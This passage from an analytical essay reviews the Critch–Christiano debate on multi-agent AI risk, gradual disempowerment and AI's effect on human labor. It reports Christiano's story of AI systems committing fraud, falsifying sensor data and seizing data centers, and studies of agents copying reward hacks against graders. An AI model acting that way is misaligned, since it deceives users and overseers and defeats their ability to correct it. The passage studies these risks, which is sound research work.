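Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would give complete and irreversible control to such incompetent systems, because an AI capable enough to get that job should also be able to forecast the risk of war. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system because it had done well in other fields, and that governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The example shows that alignment is not enough without competence. How likely the scenario is depends on whether AI becomes good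 at military planning before it becomes good at knowing its own limits.

### Christiano's own failure story

Critch's post reminded Christiano to publish a failure story he had written a few months earlier. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI takes over factories, finance and defense, and the economy grows so fast that people can no longer follow what the machines are doing, so they judge them by results. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after the enemy has corrupted the communications that would have revealed the loss.

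People respond by adding cameras, auditing the auditors, and penalizing fraud that comes to light later. For a long time this works. Drones that attack people get caught, treaties seem to hold, and most people are healthier and happier. But the AI systems are still trying to make things look good to humans, and they now build and run the sensors too. In the end they seize the data centers, feed the sensors false good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

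Christiano's story looks much like the production web, with a booming economy, factories no one understands and regulators who can't keep up. Countries also feel unable to stop alone, because their AI forecasts show that they would become militarily irrelevant unless China stopped too. But he was clear that every machine in the story is misaligned, rather than trying to help humans and failing because of how the machines interact. He also thought the story was less likely than others he could tell, because alignment is harder in it than he expected, society copes better than he expected, and the outcome is still worse.

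Rohin Shah thought both stories were reasonable descriptions of a failure worth averting. He saw Critch's as focused on poor coordination and Christiano's on poor alignment, but argued that each story depends on both problems, so neither would be very plausible if either problem were largely fixed. This seems right for the 2021 stories, but it fits Critch's 2024 account less well, because a successionist with a perfectly obedient AI could still do great harm.

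### What researchers should work on

Much of this dispute was about which problems scarce researchers should work on. Critch wanted newcomers to study how multiple AI systems learn together, how to combine the preferences of many people, and how to make systems fair and transparent. He did not want existing alignment researchers to switch fields. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

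Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, so each could make a large difference. He added that it is hard to expand a field quickly once it becomes urgent, and that companies might be satisfied with systems that only seemed to do a good job. He valued better cooperation, but preferred work on the problems that existing people and institutions have in cooperating. Shulman doubted that technical work on groups of AI systems would help much, since aligned AI could do that research later. Shah guessed that alignment was the better choice for technical researchers, but thought a person's own interests mattered more.

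Christiano did not see alignment as the only problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, which he called a minority of the ways humanity falls short of its potential.

### When AI agents copy a cheat

In 2021 there was little experimental evidence on whether AI systems that behave well alone will also behave well together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with 17 experiments and 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

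Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' code, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

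Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Over the next few rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 percent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

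These results could lend some support to Critch's view. The same model with the same instructions behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. Changes to the structure of the group, such as warnings and labels, also made a large difference without any retraining.

But the experiments fit Christiano's view better. These agents broke an explicit rule, so they are not an example of obedient systems producing a bad outcome together. When Vaid told single agents that the check would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing a teammate's work. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The group seems to have exposed an existing weakness. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting,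 since other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

The experiments also lacked the competitive pressure central to Critch's argument. No agent lost business to a faster rival, and no owner told an agent to skip its checks. In a closer test, competing owners would have obedient agents and could loosen the agents' rules, and researchers would observe whether the owners or their agents could agree to stop.

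A similar outbreak at Google DeepMind bears on Shulman's hope that honest warnings would lead to action. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the grader. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so other agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. About 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating. Governments do have such tools, so Shulman's argument depends on leaders being willing to use them while they still can.

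## Does competition push out human values and human producers?

Even if every AI system obeyed its owner, owners who care about people might steadily lose ground to owners who don't. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in the comments on Critch's 2021 post but mostly rejected it, because he thought looking after humans takes so few resources that it could hardly decide who wins.

### What it costs to look after people

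In Christiano's example, most of the economy saves 99 percent, while you save 95 percent and spend the rest. He wrote that your share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Christiano's "about half" is a fair rough summary, but the exact figure depends on what the percentages measure. If they are shares of income, and wealth grows continuously, then your wealth grows at 95/99 of everyone else's rate. Theirs multiplies by 10,000 and yours by 10^(4 × 95/99), or about 6,900, so your share falls to 0.69 of what it was. If instead wealth doubles each period, and you then keep 95 percent of your total while the others keep 99 percent of theirs, the economy needs about 13.5 periods to grow 10,000-fold. Your share then falls to (1.90/1.98)^13.5, or about 0.57, of what it was. In both cases you end up thousands of times richer than you began.

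The example assumes you own something at the start. A worker who lives on wages and loses them has nothing to reinvest. A shrinking share could also hurt people who are getting richer, because richer bidders can drive up the price of things in fixed supply, such as farmland.

Christiano added that taxes usually transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that war takes property even faster. He thought competition over savings was most likely to do harm by causing a war between blocs that save at different rates, or a race into space with insecure property rights.

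He also cited an essay by Carl Shulman about two civilizations that spread through the galaxies. One wants to fill them with happy lives, and the other only wants to expand. Shulman argued that the first could expand almost as fast, because it can put off creating happy lives until its probes have reached the most distant galaxies. The instructions for creating those lives later would take up a tiny part of each probe's memory. If they slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after traveling 10 billion light-years. Error-correcting codes would keep the instructions from mutating.

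One reader objected that this plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human. His argument is convincing for goals that can be postponed, but in Critch's scenario the resources at stake are food, water and oxygen, which people need throughout the race.

### Speed and supervision

Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run. He worried about the early years, when companies that care only about power might quickly overtake the rest. Such companies could act faster and stop asking people for approval, as the boards do when they drop their check-ins.

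A formula helps show what the two men disagree about. If one group's growth rate exceeds another's by d for time t, the first group's relative size multiplies by e^(dt). A lead of 1 percentage point a year for 30 years multiplies it by only 1.35, while a lead of 50 points a year for 5 years multiplies it by about 12. In the income version of Christiano's example, dt is only about 0.37, however long the 10,000-fold growth takes.

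Feeding people and supervising machines could have very different costs. If waiting for human approval halves a company's growth rate, the company grows only 100-fold while its rivals grow 10,000-fold, and its size relative to theirs falls to 1 percent of what it was. Christiano could answer that a well-aligned system wouldn't need constant approval, and he suspected that the difficulty of alignment was the main cost of preserving human values. Critch expected failures of coordination to add a large cost of their own. Neither estimated d or t.

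### Cultures A and B

Critch used his example of cultures A and B to explain where a lasting lead might come from. Christiano asked why A', the efficiency-minded group within A, would do better than people who care about human flourishing and also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way for B to gain influence will often be to invest in A' or copy it. More and more of the world would then work like A', he argued. Those parts of the world would cooperate easily because they all want power, and they would have a reason to hide where this is heading.

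For the last step, Critch relied on an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Companies eventually stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, who have their own goals, hide information and need monitoring. A company whose AI workers all shared the chief executive's goals would avoid nearly all of these costs and could grow much larger. It could also absorb monopolies in several industries and have them supply one another at cost. Wei Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AI system and outcompete those that refused.

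Christiano objected that this doesn't describe the production web, which consists of rival firms. A monopoly in the web would charge the other firms as much as it profitably could, and a firm that shared its infrastructure freely would lose out to one that didn't. He also asked why A' had an advantage before anyone copied it.

His objection is strong. The savings Wei Dai describes come from common goals under common control, and separate companies have no more reason to share if they want power than if they want money. The argument supports a future of a few enormous AI-run companies or states more than it supports a leaderless web. It also leaves a human in charge, since in one of Wei Dai's examples all the AI systems serve a single person. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it is much closer to a unipolar future than to the one Critch had in mind.

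### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 David Krueger, Critch's co-author on *ARCHES*, joined Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others in describing a wider process called gradual disempowerment. They argue that humans could lose control of their civilization through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system seeks power. Machines become more competitive than people at almost everything society needs, including work, decisions, art and companionship. As institutions come to depend less on people, people become less able to steer them.

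The economic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles the type 2b risk in *ARCHES*, but *Gradual Disempowerment* also applies the idea to culture and the state. AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch, and may learn to exploit human weaknesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* particularly praises the observation that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but that this constraint disappears once human labor is obsolete. Governments could become efficient AI-run bureaucracies in which citizens have little say.

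Shulman expects governments to step in before a machine economy kills everyone, but this last protection may also weaken if the state changes along with the economy.

There is still little direct evidence on the cultural side. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated those exchanges more favorably than average.

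Sharma and colleagues connect this to gradual disempowerment by suggesting that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If those teams win but express their members' values poorly, important work could move away from what people want. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, and the rise may partly reflect a change in who gave ratings. It provides little evidence about whether whole societies are losing influence.

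Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for treating technology as the main force in history. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts it, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organize. Even a mistaken belief can alter events, as when customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He therefore expects the path of AI to branch, reverse or jump.

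This criticism applies less to Critch, whose story 1c includes regulators who resist and lose. But Critch doesn't explain why they lose, and Jedlička is right that such an outcome needs an explanation. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially reassuring either, because he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

### Human and AI designers in one market

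Some people expect human workers to keep a role because they have better taste than machines, or because customers prefer things that people make. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested both ideas in an experimental market for computer games with 1,025 US participants.

Designers started from a plain game, such as falling blocks, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. They could play each version before asking for more changes. In the AI-only condition, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same coding agent and could not test the result. Customers then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one. The designers received that money.

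In the first study, customers would pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for those that people designed. A group of 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, did better than the amateurs but still did worse than the AI. Customers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative. But before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted its game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less.

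Telling customers who had designed a game made no clear difference to how much more they would pay for the AI's games. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did.

The human designers already had AI to do the programming, so the experiment isolates the value of human direction. In this market, putting a person in charge made the games worse on average. This weakens the hope that customers will protect human jobs without help from the law. However, players learn almost nothing about a game's maker in a minute of play, and people may care much more about having a human nurse or teacher. The results support the part of Critch's argument in which people lose their place as producers. They don't test whether companies would stop serving people altogether, since the customers were all human and got better games.

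### When AI firms still hire people

Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind study the same question in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), using a mathematical model of firms. They separate competence (skill at tasks) from coordination (skill at working with others). Competence raises a firm's output at any size, while coordination determines how large the firm can usefully grow.

In their main example, output per worker peaks when the number of workers reaches

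1.75 / (1 − c) − 1,

where c is the workers' average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6, and 0.95 gives 34. At 1 or above there is no best size, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. This puts Wei Dai's argument into exact form, because AI systems that share goals and information could cross a threshold that human organizations do not.

The 14 people in the example are six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Working alone, each specialist has an overall competence of 1.8, but an evenly mixed team reaches 5. Human teams can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. When such an AI arrives, all 14 keep their jobs, though the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90.

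Once AI surpasses everyone at both tasks and also crosses the coordination threshold, one giant AI firm supplies the large market. The coordinators lose their jobs. The coders and writers still find work, but only under two conditions:

- **A small market.** Customers in a niche market want too little of the product for a giant firm to benefit fully from its size.
- **A low outside wage.** People will accept jobs that pay little, because they would get only 0.25 by staying out of work, while each AI copy costs 1 to run.

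The second condition matters a great deal. In another example, Imas and colleagues raise the outside wage to 1 and gradually improve the AI's coordination. All twelve specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. If people work alongside AI in mixed firms, their jobs can instead disappear gradually as the AI becomes more competent.

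So a society might have little unemployment shortly before a sudden collapse in human work. Even having a job may not protect people much, because workers in the model stay employed by accepting low pay, which may not cover food.

Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, and they do not consider what happens if superintelligent AI keeps improving. They also assume that new firms can enter freely and that no profitable opportunity goes unused, which is close to the efficiency assumption that one reviewer doubted in Critch's stories. Today's AI systems also seem well short of the threshold. In one study the paper cites, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent.

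### Jobs, ownership and votes

Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. Many things besides AI affect that share. Even a much smaller share would not show that people had lost control of the economy, because people who lose their jobs may still own companies, vote and have the protection of the courts.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form that separates these kinds of power. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate that others could check against a public registry, so courts could trace the action to the company and its human owners. The main purpose is to settle who is responsible when one of many AI agents causes harm.

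They also consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating wealth. They reply that without A-corps, the gains from automation might go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthy behavior.

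In the model by Imas and colleagues, a tax-funded income would raise the outside wage. Fewer people might work as a result, but people could be much better off. This is a good reason not to treat unemployment as the first stage of extinction.

But Arbel and colleagues assume that humans will keep their political power, which Kulveit, Krueger and their co-authors doubt. Formal ownership may not be enough either. Duvenaud has pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. His example shows that an established elite can lose its position without anyone confiscating its property. It is much weaker evidence for human extinction, because the aristocrats became less important but did not starve.

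Taxes could also put a country at a disadvantage against its rivals. Suppose it spends 20 percent of its AI companies' income on its people while other countries reinvest everything. By the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 1,600-fold, so its size relative to theirs has fallen to 16 percent of what it was. Its people could still be extremely rich by today's standards. Staying rich would depend on how well a country of that size could defend itself and on whether its neighbors respected its property.
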